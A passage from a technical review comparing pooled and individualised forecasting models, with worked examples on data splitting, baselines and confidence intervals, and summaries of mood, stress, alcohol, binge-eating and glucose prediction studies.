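Even when there really are two groups and their means are known, grouping does worse than simple shrinkage towards 5 until the clinic has about 16 days of scores. The clinic can do better by weighting the two group means by the probability that the patient belongs to each, instead of assigning the patient to one group. After eight days, this gives an excess error of about 0.22, lower than with either grouping or shrinkage. Ma and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their method, in which a series belongs partly to several groups and its forecast is a weighted average of the groups' forecasts.

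## How should pooled and individualised forecasts be compared?

The same model can score well or badly depending on the accuracy measure and the data held out for testing. Suppose the personal means in a panel have a variance of 9, and each person's scores vary around their own mean with a variance of 1. A model that always forecasts each person's mean has a mean squared error of 1 against a total variance of 10, so its R², the share of variance it explains, is 0.9 across the panel. Its R² within each person is 0, because its forecast for that person never changes.

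A model that always predicts each person's mean has an overall R² equal to the intraclass correlation, which is 0.11 in the symptom panel and 0.40 in a typical diary study. In *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, a study of 133 people, each person's mean alone explained 40% of the variance in negative mood and 36% in positive mood on test data. A mood model with an R² of 0.4 may therefore be unable to predict which of a person's days will be bad.

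An individualised regression gives each series its own intercept as well as its own slopes. If it forecasts better than a pooled regression with a single intercept, the separate intercepts may be the whole reason. To find out whether separate slopes help, the forecaster should compare it with a model that has separate intercepts and common slopes.

Forecasters can also score levels and changes separately. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of video diaries to estimate 238 people's post-traumatic stress symptoms on the same day. The table shows the correlations between estimated and actual scores across all ratings, across people's averages, and within each person.

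| Test data | All ratings | Between people | Within people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later days of people in the training data | 0.655 | 0.962 | 0.297 |
| People not in the training data | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.285 |

The model predicted daily changes about as well for people it had not been trained on as for people it had. Nearly all the benefit of training on a person's data came from predicting that person's level more accurately.

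In *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, the best model had a 0.83 probability of ranking a moment with suicidal thoughts above one without. Replacing every prediction with that person's average prediction raised this probability to 0.86. Within individuals, the median probability was 0.70, based on only 39 of the 64 people because the other 25 gave the same answer throughout the test period.

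### What each way of splitting the data tests

A forecaster can hold back randomly chosen records, later days or whole people for testing. Suppose a clinic has 30 days of symptom scores per patient and uses nose length as a predictor. Each patient's nose length is different and unrelated to their symptoms. The model finds the training patient with the most similar nose length and forecasts that patient's average score.

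| Data held back | Error of the nose model | Error of the population average |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the records | 4.17 | 4.5 |
| The last fifth of each patient's days | 4.17 | 4.5 |
| A fifth of the patients | 5.13 | 4.5 |

In the first two rows, the nearest nose belongs to the same patient, so the model forecasts that patient's own average over 24 days. For a new patient, it forecasts another patient's average. Splitting by record leaks the patients' identities, so a clinic that wants to forecast for new patients would wrongly conclude that noses help. For known patients, noses do improve the forecasts, although a patient number would work equally well.

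For known patients, random splitting turns forecasting into filling gaps, which is easier. If each patient drifts independently with a variance of 0.12 per day, forecasting tomorrow's score with the best exponential weights gives an excess error of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for filling in a single missing day from the scores before and after it.

The choice of split can reverse a conclusion. Ganesan and colleagues trained one type of model on 1,008 diary entries from 20 people and tested it on 421 other entries, in three ways. The table gives the average absolute error on a symptom scale from 1 to 5.

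| Data held back | Language model | Average of the training scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 0.520 | 0.660 |
| New people | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| Later days of the same people | 0.455 | 0.598 |

With so few people to learn from, the model was worse than a constant forecast for new people. In the larger sample, with 190 people in training, language models beat the constant forecast for new people.

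### The dispute over splitting by person

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, brought the problem to wide attention in digital health. They used phone sensor data from 30 people to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting. When they split the data by person, the error fell from 27% to 7% as they trained on more people. When they split it by record, the error was about 2% even with two people.

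They also simulated patients and healthy people, with 100 records per person and 10 measurements per record, and tested the trained models on 10 further people. Splitting the data by person gave an error estimate close to the true error, but splitting by record gave one that was far too low, especially with few people, because the people in a small group are easy to tell apart.

Their review of 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions found that 28 had split their data by record. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13% in studies that had split by person. The two groups studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole gap, but the simulation also found lower error when data were split by record.

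One of the reviewers, Max Little, disagreed, and the exchange appears in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little argued that people often differ so much that holding out a person gives the training and test data different distributions, so the model misses part of the pattern and looks worse than it is. He added that no way of splitting the data can remove other confounders. For example, if all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can tell the two groups apart by age.

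The point about confounders is right. The first objection is weaker, because a clinic that treats new patients will face the same difference between them and the people in its training data. The second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, argued that the split should depend on the purpose. He recommended holding out all the data from some people to test a diagnosis for new patients, and holding out later measurements to test a prognosis that may use a patient's past. Saeb and colleagues agreed, and stressed that a random split suits neither purpose.

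Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, measured the leak by shuffling the diagnoses between people. They gave all of a person's records the same new label, then split by record as usual. A model trained on these labels cannot learn the disease, so any accuracy above chance comes from recognising people. With voice recordings from 22 people, half with Parkinson's disease, the model's typical accuracy on the shuffled labels was 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It did no better with the real labels. Their results also showed some of the underfitting that Little described, but underfitting alone could not explain the gap.

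Leaving time between training and test data does not remove the leak. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) found in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* that people remained recognisable from their brain recordings over 199 days.

### Baselines and scaled errors

A model for known people should beat at least three simple forecasts: the person's own average, the last value, and the value one season ago, such as last Monday's sales for next Monday. For a stationary series with a long history, the last value is better than the average if the correlation between consecutive observations is above 0.5. The same rule applies to the value one season ago, using the correlation between observations one season apart.

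*Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* (Allgaier and Pryss, 2024) compared such rules on seven sets of phone questionnaires. The person's last answer was the best simple rule in all three studies in which people typically answered at least once a day. The average of the person's earlier answers was best in three of the four studies with a week or more between answers, as expected if correlations fade with time. These rules were about as accurate as a random forest, though Allgaier and Pryss had not tuned the forest.

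DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) reviewed studies that predicted mood or stress from sensor data and found that about 77% did not compare their models with a personal baseline (*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*). They propose "user lift", which is the personal baseline's error minus the model's error for each person. In their tests on 46 people, models based on phone location had no significant lift for stress or happiness.

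Three of those models predicted a level of stress or happiness, and their errors were 2% to 4% higher than the baseline's. That gap is probably an artefact, because DeMasi and colleagues calculated each person's average from all the days, including the day being predicted. With 30 days, leaving that day out raises the baseline's error by about 3%. The models had therefore probably learned the personal averages and little else.

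Averages over a panel also need a common scale, since otherwise the best-selling products dominate the result. Percentage errors fail when sales are zero. The mean absolute scaled error divides each series' forecast error by the error of a last-value or seasonal forecast on the training data. However, the last value is a poor forecast for noisy series, which makes it a weak benchmark. In the symptom panel, a forecaster who knew every personal mean would score 0.71, and the population average would score 0.75. An error 25% below the benchmark's therefore requires no knowledge of the individual patient here.

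Pooling can lower the average error while making the forecasts worse for most series, as it did for US consumer prices. Forecasters should therefore also report how the gains vary across series.

### Equal tuning and honest significance tests

Pooled and individualised models should get the same inputs, the same history and the same number of attempts. Suppose ten versions of a pooled model are equally accurate, and chance moves each one's test error by about 1%, independently of the others. The best of the ten will look about 1.5% better than it is, so it will also look about that much better than a single individualised model that is just as accurate. Choosing the versions on separate validation data avoids this.

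Individualised models also need tuning, for example of the window length or the number of lags. One person's record is often too short for tuning, but the forecaster can choose the single setting with the lowest average validation error across everybody. The best setting also depends on the task. Ganesan and colleagues summarised each diary entry as a list of numbers, and lists of 64 to 128 numbers worked best for new people, while lists of about 512 worked best for later days of known people.

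Significance tests should treat people, rather than records, as the independent units. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies of 20 to 80 people with 8 to 30 recordings each, in which nothing predicted the diagnosis. Tests at the 5% level that treated the recordings as independent gave false positives in 70% to 80% of the studies. A test that shuffled diagnoses between people did so in 2.5% to 10%. Choosing the best of eight models and ignoring that choice in the shuffling test raised the false-positive rate to 24%, and repeating the whole search for every shuffle lowered it to 4%. Each rate is rough because it comes from only a few dozen simulations. To compare two forecasting methods in the same way, a test can use one error difference per person and check whether those differences average zero.

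### Why tests of equal slopes mislead

Econometricians have traditionally decided whether to pool by testing whether all the series have the same slopes. Kutta and colleagues object that these tests are so powerful in large panels that they reject equality even when the differences are too small to matter for forecasting.

The symptom panel shows the problem, with means in place of slopes. Suppose the personal means had a variance of only 0.05, and the clinic had eight days of scores per patient. Pooling would then be clearly better, with an error of 4.05 against 4.5. The standard test compares the spread of the patients' averages with the spread that noise alone would produce. At the 5% level, it would reject equal means in 18% of panels with 100 patients, 69% of panels with 1,000, and practically all panels with 10,000, although pooling is better in all three cases. The test detects whether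 the means differ, but the choice of forecast depends on whether they differ enough to outweigh the noise in eight days of data.

### An interval for the difference in error

Kutta and colleagues estimate that difference directly. They split the individualised error minus the pooled error into E₁ − E₂ − E₃:

- E₁ is the estimation error of the individualised models, which Pesaran and colleagues write as h/T.
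- E₂ is the error from ignoring the differences between series, their Δ.
- E₃ is the error from estimating the pooled parameters. It shrinks in proportion to 1/(NT), so they neglect it.

In the symptom panel with 100 patients and eight days, E₁ is 0.5, E₂ is about 0.5 and E₃ is 0.005. The forecaster cannot observe E₂, but can calculate Ê, the average squared gap between the individualised forecasts and the pooled one. Ê includes both the true differences between patients and the noise in the individual estimates, so it is close to E₁ + E₂. Subtracting twice an estimate of E₁ therefore leaves about E₂ − E₁, the pooled error minus the individualised error. After eight days Ê is about 1, so this difference is about 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the two methods have about the same error.

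The 95% confidence interval is

Ê − 2Ê₁ ± 1.96 τ/(√N T),

where τ measures the sampling variation and has to be estimated from the data. Kutta and colleagues' printed formula has the equivalent of 1.645 in place of 1.96, which would give a 90% interval, but their simulated intervals behave like 95% ones. An interval entirely below zero favours pooling, and one entirely above zero favours individualised models.

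With 100 patients and a known noise variance, a typical interval for the symptom panel runs from −0.89 to −0.11 after four days, −0.24 to 0.24 after eight, and 0.10 to 0.40 after 16. For the panel with a variance of 0.05 and 1,000 patients, it runs from −0.50 to −0.40, which favours pooling even though the test of equal means usually rejects equality.

The method assumes that:

- The predictors are independent of the errors. This rules out earlier values of the series as predictors, and with them every autoregression.
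- Errors may be correlated over time and between series, but the correlation must fade quickly in both directions. A shock that hits all the series at once breaks this assumption.
- The errors in the forecast period are independent of earlier ones.
- The slopes are fixed numbers and differ only moderately, so that neither method is obviously better.
- N grows more slowly than T².

Kutta and colleagues tested the interval on simulated panels with five predictors, running 5,000 simulations for each setting. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true difference in panels of 500 series. In the panels with different slopes, the slopes were 1 for half the series and 2 for the other half.

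| Simulated panel | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 40 | T = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equal slopes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Independent errors, different slopes | 97% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.3 from one period to the next, different slopes | 94% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Separate intercepts, equal slopes | 36% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Separate intercepts, different slopes | 63% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
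| Error variance depends on a predictor, equal slopes | 99% | 90% | 80% | 76% |

The interval is unreliable for panels with separate intercepts and only 10 periods, where the choice between pooling and individualising often matters most. With equal slopes and independent errors, it is nearly twice as wide as it needs to be, which makes it harder to confirm that pooling is better. Modelling the changing variance removed the failure in the last row.

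The interval can be used only to compare pooled and individualised least squares. Partial pooling may beat both, but the forecaster needs errors on held-out data to check this, or to compare neural networks or autoregressions.

### A protocol for known and new people

Suppose the clinic has 100 patients with 100 days of scores each. The following procedure tests forecasts for both known and new patients:

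1. **Fix the plan.** Write down the forecast horizon, the inputs, the error measure, the methods and the number of settings to try for each, before looking at any results. Langener, Siepe and colleagues (2024), in *A template and tutorial for preregistering studies using passive smartphone measures*, provide a form for registering such choices.
2. **Divide the data by person and by time.** Set aside 20 patients completely. For the other 80, use days 1 to 60 for training, days 61 to 70 for validation and days 71 to 100 for testing.
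3. **Tune each method for each task.** For known patients, choose the settings that forecast days 61 to 70 best. For new patients, choose them by leaving out some of the 80 patients in turn. Then refit on days 1 to 70.
4. **Test on known patients.** Forecast days 71 to 100 for the 80 patients, using only scores from before each forecast. Compare every method with the patient's own average, the last value and the value a week earlier.
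5. **Test on new patients.** Treat the 20 patients as if they joined on day 71. Forecast their scores with no history, then after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days. Here the population average is the first baseline to beat.
6. **Rotate the patients.** Repeat steps 2 to 5 with a different 20 patients set aside each time, until every patient has been new once.
7. **Score by patient.** Report the average error, the within-person correlation and the spread of the gains. For confidence intervals, resample whole patients instead of days.

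Step 5 measures the break-even length directly. In the symptom panel, the patient's own average would become as accurate as the population average at about eight days. One forecast per patient is too noisy to show this, because with 100 patients the difference between the two errors would have a standard error of about 0.41. Keeping the eight-day estimate fixed and scoring it on the remaining 22 days reduces the standard error to 0.13, provided the patients' means do not drift over those days.

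## What do studies of mood, stress and behaviour show?

Psychologists have tested pooled and individualised models on panels much like the clinic's. Tens to hundreds of people answer short questionnaires on their phones, from eight times a day to once every week or two, for two weeks to a year. In many of these studies a phone or watch also records location, steps, screen use and sleep, and researchers try to predict the answers from those records. An app that predicted them well could offer help during a bad spell without needing a questionnaire.

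Studies appear to conflict on whether pooled or individual models predict better. Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, predicted students' depression scores much better with a separate model for each student than with one model for all. Leenaerts, Soyster and colleagues (2024), in *Person-specific and pooled prediction models for binge eating, alcohol use*, got better predictions from pooled models. Much of the difference depends on whether the pooled model had information about each person's usual level. The type of model does not explain it, because both teams used elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and can drop weak predictors.

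### Separate slopes or only separate intercepts?

Balliu and colleagues followed students in Los Angeles who had mild to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. They analysed the 183 who completed at least five assessments, each scored from 0 to 100. A typical student completed 13 assessments over 171 days. Phone data yielded 1,325 features, such as how last week's sleep compared with last month's. They trained the models on the first 70% of each student's record and used them to predict the remaining 30%.

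The plain pooled model had one intercept and one slope per feature, shared by all students. A second pooled model added an indicator variable for each student, equal to 1 on that student's days and 0 otherwise. Students then had their own intercepts but shared the same slopes, as in a fixed-effects model.

| | Pooled | Pooled, own intercepts | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error per student | 20.1–23% | 14.5–20.4% | 13.3–18.9% |
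| Students predicted significantly | 58.7% | 65.7% | 79.0% |
| Variance explained, all students together | below 5% | 30–46% | 37–66% |

The ranges cover several ways of filling in scores between assessments, and the first two rows cover the 143 students with enough test data. Judging by the ends of the ranges, separate intercepts account for roughly 60% to 80% of the gap in median error between the plain pooled model and the separate models. Differences between students accounted for 42% of the variance in scores. At that share, a student's own average should predict better than the population's after two independent assessments, and a typical student had about nine for training.

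The contribution of the separate slopes is harder to judge. The phone data were daily but the assessments came about ten days apart, so Balliu and colleagues drew a smooth curve through each student's scores and used its daily values as the outcome. A typical student had only about four real scores in the test period. The separate models explained 66% of the variance with a very smooth curve, but 37% when each score was carried forward until the next one.

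The significance tests evidently counted the filled-in days as separate observations. For one student, the variety of places visited had a correlation of 0.40 with depression and a p-value below one in ten billion, which is impossible with a few dozen assessments. The shares of 79% and 59% are therefore both too high. The separate models still performed better when Balliu and colleagues used only the real assessments.

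They also report that phone data cut the separate models' error by about two-thirds, compared with a baseline that used only the student's intercept and the day of the study. But this baseline had a median error of about 40%, twice that of the plain pooled model. A trend fitted to the first 70% of a record can predict the rest very badly, and the student's average would probably have been a much stronger baseline.

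*Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in 242 outpatients in Berlin with depression, anxiety and related disorders. The patients rated their negative emotions eight times a day for two weeks, giving about 86 usable ratings each. The models used watch and phone data from the two hours before each rating. The table gives the average absolute error, on a scale from 1 to 7, for the last fifth of each patient's ratings.

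| Model | 218 patients in the training data | 24 patients left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all patients | 0.943 | 0.874 |
| Pooled random forest | 0.932 | 0.867 |
| The same, with age, medication and similar inputs | 0.846 | 0.931 |
| Patient's own average | 0.600 | 0.682 |
| Random forest plus partially pooled intercepts | 0.596 | 0.857 |
| Neural network with a learned code for each patient | 0.609 | 0.693 |

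For each patient left out of training, the neural network and the patient's own average used the first 80% of that patient's ratings, while the other models used none. The best model with personal intercepts improved on the patient's own average by 0.004 points. Inputs such as age and medication improved predictions for patients in the training data but worsened them for new patients, probably because 218 people are too few to learn how such traits relate to mood.

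Phanord and colleagues found a similar result with their 24 students. A model given only the student's identity explained 17% to 50% of the variance, depending on the rating, and adding the phone data barely changed this (18% to 49%). Separate models for each student scored highest across the whole panel, at 22% to 54%, but within the individual test sets they did worse than predicting the mean, at −6% to −16%. Each student had about 116 usable days, half of which were used for testing.

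### Predicting changes from a person's usual level

Researchers can remove differences in people's usual levels from the comparison by subtracting each person's average from the outcome. Aalbers, Hendrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Smartphone-Tracked Digital Markers of Momentary Subjective Stress in College Students*, did this with 224 Dutch students, who rated their stress five times a day for up to 60 days and completed 198 surveys on average. The inputs were the previous hour's app use, sleep estimated from phone activity, and the time and date. The pooled models predicted stress for students not in the training data, while the separate models predicted it for the last fifth of each student's surveys. Each approach used three algorithms, so the results below are given as ranges.

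| | Pooled | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between predicted and actual stress | 0.15–0.19 | 0.00–0.09 |
| Students with a significant positive correlation | 51–55% | 14–23% |
| Median absolute error, in points out of 7 | 0.84 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Median absolute error of the student's own average | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The correlations favour pooling, though by less than the shares of significant results suggest. The pooled model's predictions covered about 198 surveys per student, so a correlation of 0.14 was significant, whereas the separate model's covered about 40 and needed a correlation of 0.31.

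Neither approach reduced the typical error below that of the student's own average. Aalbers and colleagues report that at least one of the three separate models beat the average for 80% of students. If all four forecasts were equally good, this would happen by chance for 75%. The pooled models beat the average for only 4% to 10% of students, but their average was harder to beat because it covered the student's whole record, including the surveys to be predicted.

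Text can reveal more about a person's feelings than a log of app use. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked 97 adolescents near Boston to rate their sadness, anger and nervousness and to write briefly about their thoughts and their best and worst recent moments. The adolescents completed 7,680 surveys, about 79 each. The researchers turned the written answers into numbers by counting types of words, extracting topics and having the language model GPT-4 rate the emotions. The table shows how well these numbers predicted the average of the three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4.

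| | Pooled, all surveys together | Pooled, scored within each person | Separate, scored within each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, R² | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random forest, typical error | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Elastic net, R² | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Elastic net, typical error | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Most of the pooled random forest's R² of 0.38 came from distinguishing adolescents who usually felt bad from those who usually felt fine. Within a person, the pooled and separate models tied on R², but the separate models had lower error. Fisher and colleagues calculated R² as a squared correlation, which stays the same if every prediction for a person is one point too high. The typical error (root mean squared error) increases when predictions are consistently too high or too low. The separate models' lower error could therefore come largely from fitting an intercept for each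 person, and a pooled model with personal intercepts might have matched it.

The tie on R² is surprising because the useful cues differed so much between people. Writing about family went with bad moods for one adolescent, and writing about work did for another. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the pooled model made up for missing these personal cues by combining many weak cues that most people share, which it could estimate from thousands of surveys. GPT-4's ratings of the adolescents' answers support this, since they also had an average R² of 0.10 even though the researchers did not train GPT-4 on any of the adolescents' data.

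Fisher and colleagues picked the best of all their models for each adolescent, and that model's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for 91% to 95% of the adolescents. They picked each model using the same surveys on which they reported this result, so a forecaster who had to choose beforehand should expect a lower percentage.

### Drinking and binge eating

Pooled models have predicted alcohol use at least as well as separate models for each person. Soyster and Ashlock describe a comparison they made with A. J. Fisher, in which college students answered eight phone surveys a day for 15 days. There were 33 students, according to the review *Leveraging Machine Learning to Advance Alcohol Research*. Elastic net models used 40 variables, including mood, craving and who the students were with, to predict alcohol use about two hours later.

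| | Separate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking or not, share predicted correctly | 76% | 78% |
| Craving, R² | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Wanting to drink, R² | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The differences were not significant. The figures for drinking are also hard to judge without knowing how often the students drank, because a model that always predicts no drinking can score highly if drinking is rare. Soyster and Ashlock still prefer separate models for therapy, since a clinician can build one for a client without anyone else's data.

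Leenaerts and colleagues tested the question on a larger scale, with 120 women who had bulimia, alcohol use disorder or both. Over 12 months, the women were surveyed in seven three-week bursts, eight times a day on Thursdays, Fridays and Saturdays, and each answered about 240 surveys. The models predicted events from the previous survey, on average 102 minutes earlier. The accuracy below is the probability that a model ranks an occasion with the event above one without it, calculated separately for each patient.

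| Event | Separate: median accuracy | Patients scored | Pooled: median accuracy | Patients scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binge eating | 0.61 | 48 | 0.71 | 66 |
| Alcohol use | 0.80 | 43 | 0.90 | 63 |
| Binge drinking | 0.85 | 13 | 0.93 | 49 |

A patient's usual level could not determine the result of this comparison, because accuracy was measured by comparing occasions only within each patient. Leenaerts and colleagues also centred each patient's continuous predictors on her own mean.

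The separate models were limited mainly by how rare the events were. Patients with alcohol use disorder typically reported binge drinking in 4% of surveys, or about nine times over the study, while the models had up to 110 predictors. Leenaerts and colleagues could fit a separate model only for patients with more than four events, which left 13 of 70 patients for binge drinking. The pooled model learned from everyone's events, and many patterns were common across patients. Drinking was more likely in the evening, after a craving and when the patient had already been drinking.

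The medians cover different patients, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers also split the surveys at random instead of by date, which makes both kinds of model look somewhat better than they are. Even with that advantage, only half of the pooled model's alarms for drinking and a third of its alarms for binge eating were right.

### When does a personal model catch up?

In *Using Machine Learning to Derive Just-In-Time and Personalized Predictors of Stress* (2019), Rozet, Kronish and colleagues proposed using the two approaches in sequence. They studied 77 healthy adults in New York who rated their stress every evening for up to a year and wore an activity tracker. The models used the previous three days' stress, exercise and weather to predict whether a day's stress would be above or below the person's own median.

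The table shows the share of days predicted correctly as more of each record was used for training. The baseline always predicts the person's median, and the separate models are decision trees.

| Training share (average days) | Baseline | Pooled elastic net | Separate, everyone | Separate, 16 people with over 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (17) | 65% | 73% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% (27) | 69% | 77% | 63% | 64% |
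| 70% (38) | 72% | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| 80% (43) | 73% | 78% | 75% | 85% |

With 27 days of data or fewer, the separate models did worse than the baseline. Rozet and colleagues conclude that separate models overtake pooled ones after about 50 days. Their main comparison, 75% against 72%, uses a pooled recurrent neural network, but their simpler pooled elastic net reached 78%.

The case for a crossover therefore rests on the 16 people with long records, and the published accuracies of the pooled models are for all participants, not for those 16. People who keep up daily ratings for months may also have more regular lives. For the nine people with over 100 days, the separate models' accuracy rose from 66% to 83% when the training share rose from 60% to 70%. Training on an extra tenth of each record is unlikely to explain such a large gain. The test days also changed, and with nine people a few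 unusual weeks can move the average a lot.

Rozet and colleagues suggest a "warm start", which begins with the pooled model and then either switches to the personal one or gives it more weight as its recent accuracy improves. They reported the accuracy of the two kinds of model but not of the warm start. Tomkins and colleagues tested a gradually weighted average of this kind on step counts, and it was among their most accurate methods.

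The pooled model had a good deal of personal information from the start, because its inputs included the person's last three ratings. A missed rating made the day unusable, which excluded some of the worst periods. Stress averaged 2.9 on days that followed three rated days and 3.6 on days that followed three missed ones. An app that relies on recent ratings may therefore have the least information when its user is most stressed.

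### Noise and real differences between people

Part of the disagreement may arise because slopes differ only a little between people. Suppose the clinic measures sleep and mood in standard deviations, and sleep explains only a small part of mood. A slope estimated from T independent ratings of one patient then has an error variance of about 1/T. If the patients' true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, using the average slope for everyone gives an error variance of 0.01, and a separate slope needs 100 ratings to match that. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it needs 25. With 79 surveys per adolescent and 198 per Dutch student, either method can therefore forecast better when slopes differ only a little.

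In the Dutch study, the two stress questions had a within-person reliability of 0.71, which means that about 29% of the variation in a student's ratings was measurement error. This error raises the break-even length by about 40%, because it makes the differences between slopes look smaller relative to the total variation. It does not explain why the predictions were so weak, however, since perfectly reliable ratings would have raised the best median correlation only from 0.19 to about 0.23.

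Many of these researchers argue for individual models because a feature goes with better mood in some people and worse in others. Short records produce such reversals by chance. If the true slope were 0.1 for everyone, about 16% of people would still get a negative estimate from 100 ratings each. In the Los Angeles study, the correlation between depression and the variety of places visited ranged from −0.59 in one student to 0.40 in another. If the two were unrelated, about nine of the 183 students would still have a correlation above 0.55 or below −0.55 by chance, given 13 independent assessments each.

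Partially pooling the slopes would reduce such chance reversals, but Balliu and colleagues judged such a model hard to fit with so many features.

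## What do studies of glucose and other physiological signals show?

Blood glucose is a good test case for pooling because the records are long, people respond differently to the same meal or insulin dose, and every new user starts with no record. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and must take it by injection or pump. Many wear a sensor that measures glucose in the fluid under the skin every 5 to 15 minutes. A sensor that takes a reading every 5 minutes records 2,016 a week, while people in the mood studies rarely gave more than 250 ratings in total.

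*Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* (Khadem, Nemat and colleagues, 2026) lists carbohydrate intake, physical activity and insulin dose as the main influences on glucose. The effects of these factors vary between people. *Artificial Intelligence for Glucose Prediction and Glycemic Management in Diabetes* (Alqarni, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 67 adults with type 2 diabetes in which the variables that predicted high glucose after meals differed from person to person.

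Neighbouring glucose readings are very similar. If the correlation between two readings halves with every three hours between them, averaging a day's 288 readings estimates the person's mean glucose about as precisely as averaging three independent readings would. But a forecast for the next 30 or 60 minutes depends mostly on the latest readings and how fast they are changing. The differences between people that matter for these forecasts are mainly in how their glucose changes, such as how quickly it falls after a dose of insulin.

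### From the population to the person

Most recent glucose forecasters use neural networks, which are hard to train on one person's data. The usual solution is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on the target data:

1. Train one network on the records of many people.
2. Give the network to a new user. It forecasts from the last hour or two of readings, so it works from the first day.
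3. After some days, continue training on the user's own record, and stop when the error on held-out data no longer falls.

Fine-tuning that stops early is a form of shrinkage. Suppose the clinic starts each patient in the symptom panel at the population mean of 5, and each training step moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance to the patient's own average. After k steps, the weight on the patient's own average is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The best weight after eight days of scores is 0.5, which takes about seven steps. After 32 days it is 0.8, which takes about 15. Too many steps on a short record bring the estimate close to the patient's own noisy average.

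Shen and Kleinberg (2025), in *Personalized Blood Glucose Forecasting from Limited CGM Data Using Incrementally Retrained LSTM*, tested how much the starting point matters. They used records from people with type 1 diabetes, 126 in the OpenAPS data set and 226 in Replace-BG. In the first experiment, each person's network started from scratch, trained on that person's first days of data, and then trained again on each new week whose readings differed significantly from the previous week's. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the OpenAPS data for networks that started with seven days of data.

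| Days of the person's own data | People | Error 30 minutes ahead (mg/dL) | Error 60 minutes ahead (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 126 | 20.15 | 28.04 |
| 21 | 126 | 18.92 | 25.62 |
| 49 | 126 | 15.61 | 22.46 |
| 105 | 114 | 13.23 | 19.31 |
| 210 | 95 | 11.25 | 16.32 |
| 350 | 67 | 9.25 | 14.72 |
| 560 | 39 | 8.31 | 13.38 |

The group stayed the same over the first 49 days, and the 30-minute error fell by 23%. The later rows are harder to interpret because only 39 of the 126 people had 560 days of data, and those 39 may have had steadier glucose from the start. The reported errors are probably a little too low, because Shen and Kleinberg measured them on the day after each training block and seem to have used the same day to decide when to stop training.

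In the second experiment, Shen and Kleinberg started each user with a pretrained network, though not a pooled one. They took 20 of the OpenAPS networks, each trained on more than 1,000 days of one person's data, and gave each user the one that best forecast that user's first day. They then continued training it on the user's own data. These networks improved faster over the first few updates than those trained from scratch, but both kinds eventually reached the same average error, 8.33 mg/dL for OpenAPS and 13.17 mg/dL for Replace-BG.

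The borrowed networks' head start may have been smaller than it looked, because they trained every day for the first 50 days while the others trained weekly after their first block. The 126 users also included the 20 people who had supplied the networks, and these people could apparently receive their own network, already trained on their later data. The eventual tie is more convincing, because the starting point should matter less after hundreds of days of further training.

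People whose glucose varied a lot needed more data at the start. With two days in the first training block, their average error on OpenAPS was 12.64 mg/dL, and with ten days it was 10.53. For people with steadier glucose, the errors were 10.85 and 10.14. Adding insulin doses and meals as inputs raised the average error across all users from 10.23 to 11.63. Shen and Kleinberg suggest that meals are too few and too unreliably reported for a network to learn their effect from one person. Pooling can reduce this kind of problem.

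In radiotherapy, the beam has to follow a lung tumour that moves as the patient breathes. Rotsart de Hertaing, Manjah and Macq (2026), in *Multi-Patient Vision Transformer for Markerless Tumor Motion Forecasting*, forecast this motion one second ahead from simulated X-ray images of 13 patients. Networks trained only on the patient's own planning scan were no better than a network trained on the other patients, except for a slight gain with very large training sets, the largest of which had 25,000 images and took about a day to generate and train on. Because all of a patient's images came from a single scan, they contained much less information than the same number of separate observations. Fine-tuning the shared network on a few images from the treatment session matched or beat the patient-specific networks with less patient-specific training.

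### Who is in the training population?

A pooled glucose model may work less well for people unlike those it learned from. Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, tested this on 101 White and 104 Black Americans with type 1 diabetes, who had a median of nine weeks of data. For each person, they trained 11 networks, each on 100 other people, with the share of White people rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. They fine-tuned each network on the person's own record and tested it on the person's last week. They also trained a network on the person's record alone.

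The table gives the typical error one hour ahead, in mmol/L (1 mmol/L is 18 mg/dL). The ranges cover the 11 racial mixes.

| Forecast | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Last reading | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Network trained on the person alone | 2.54 | 2.63 |
| Network trained on 100 other people | 2.01–2.04 | 2.05–2.06 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the person | 2.01–2.02 | 2.00 |

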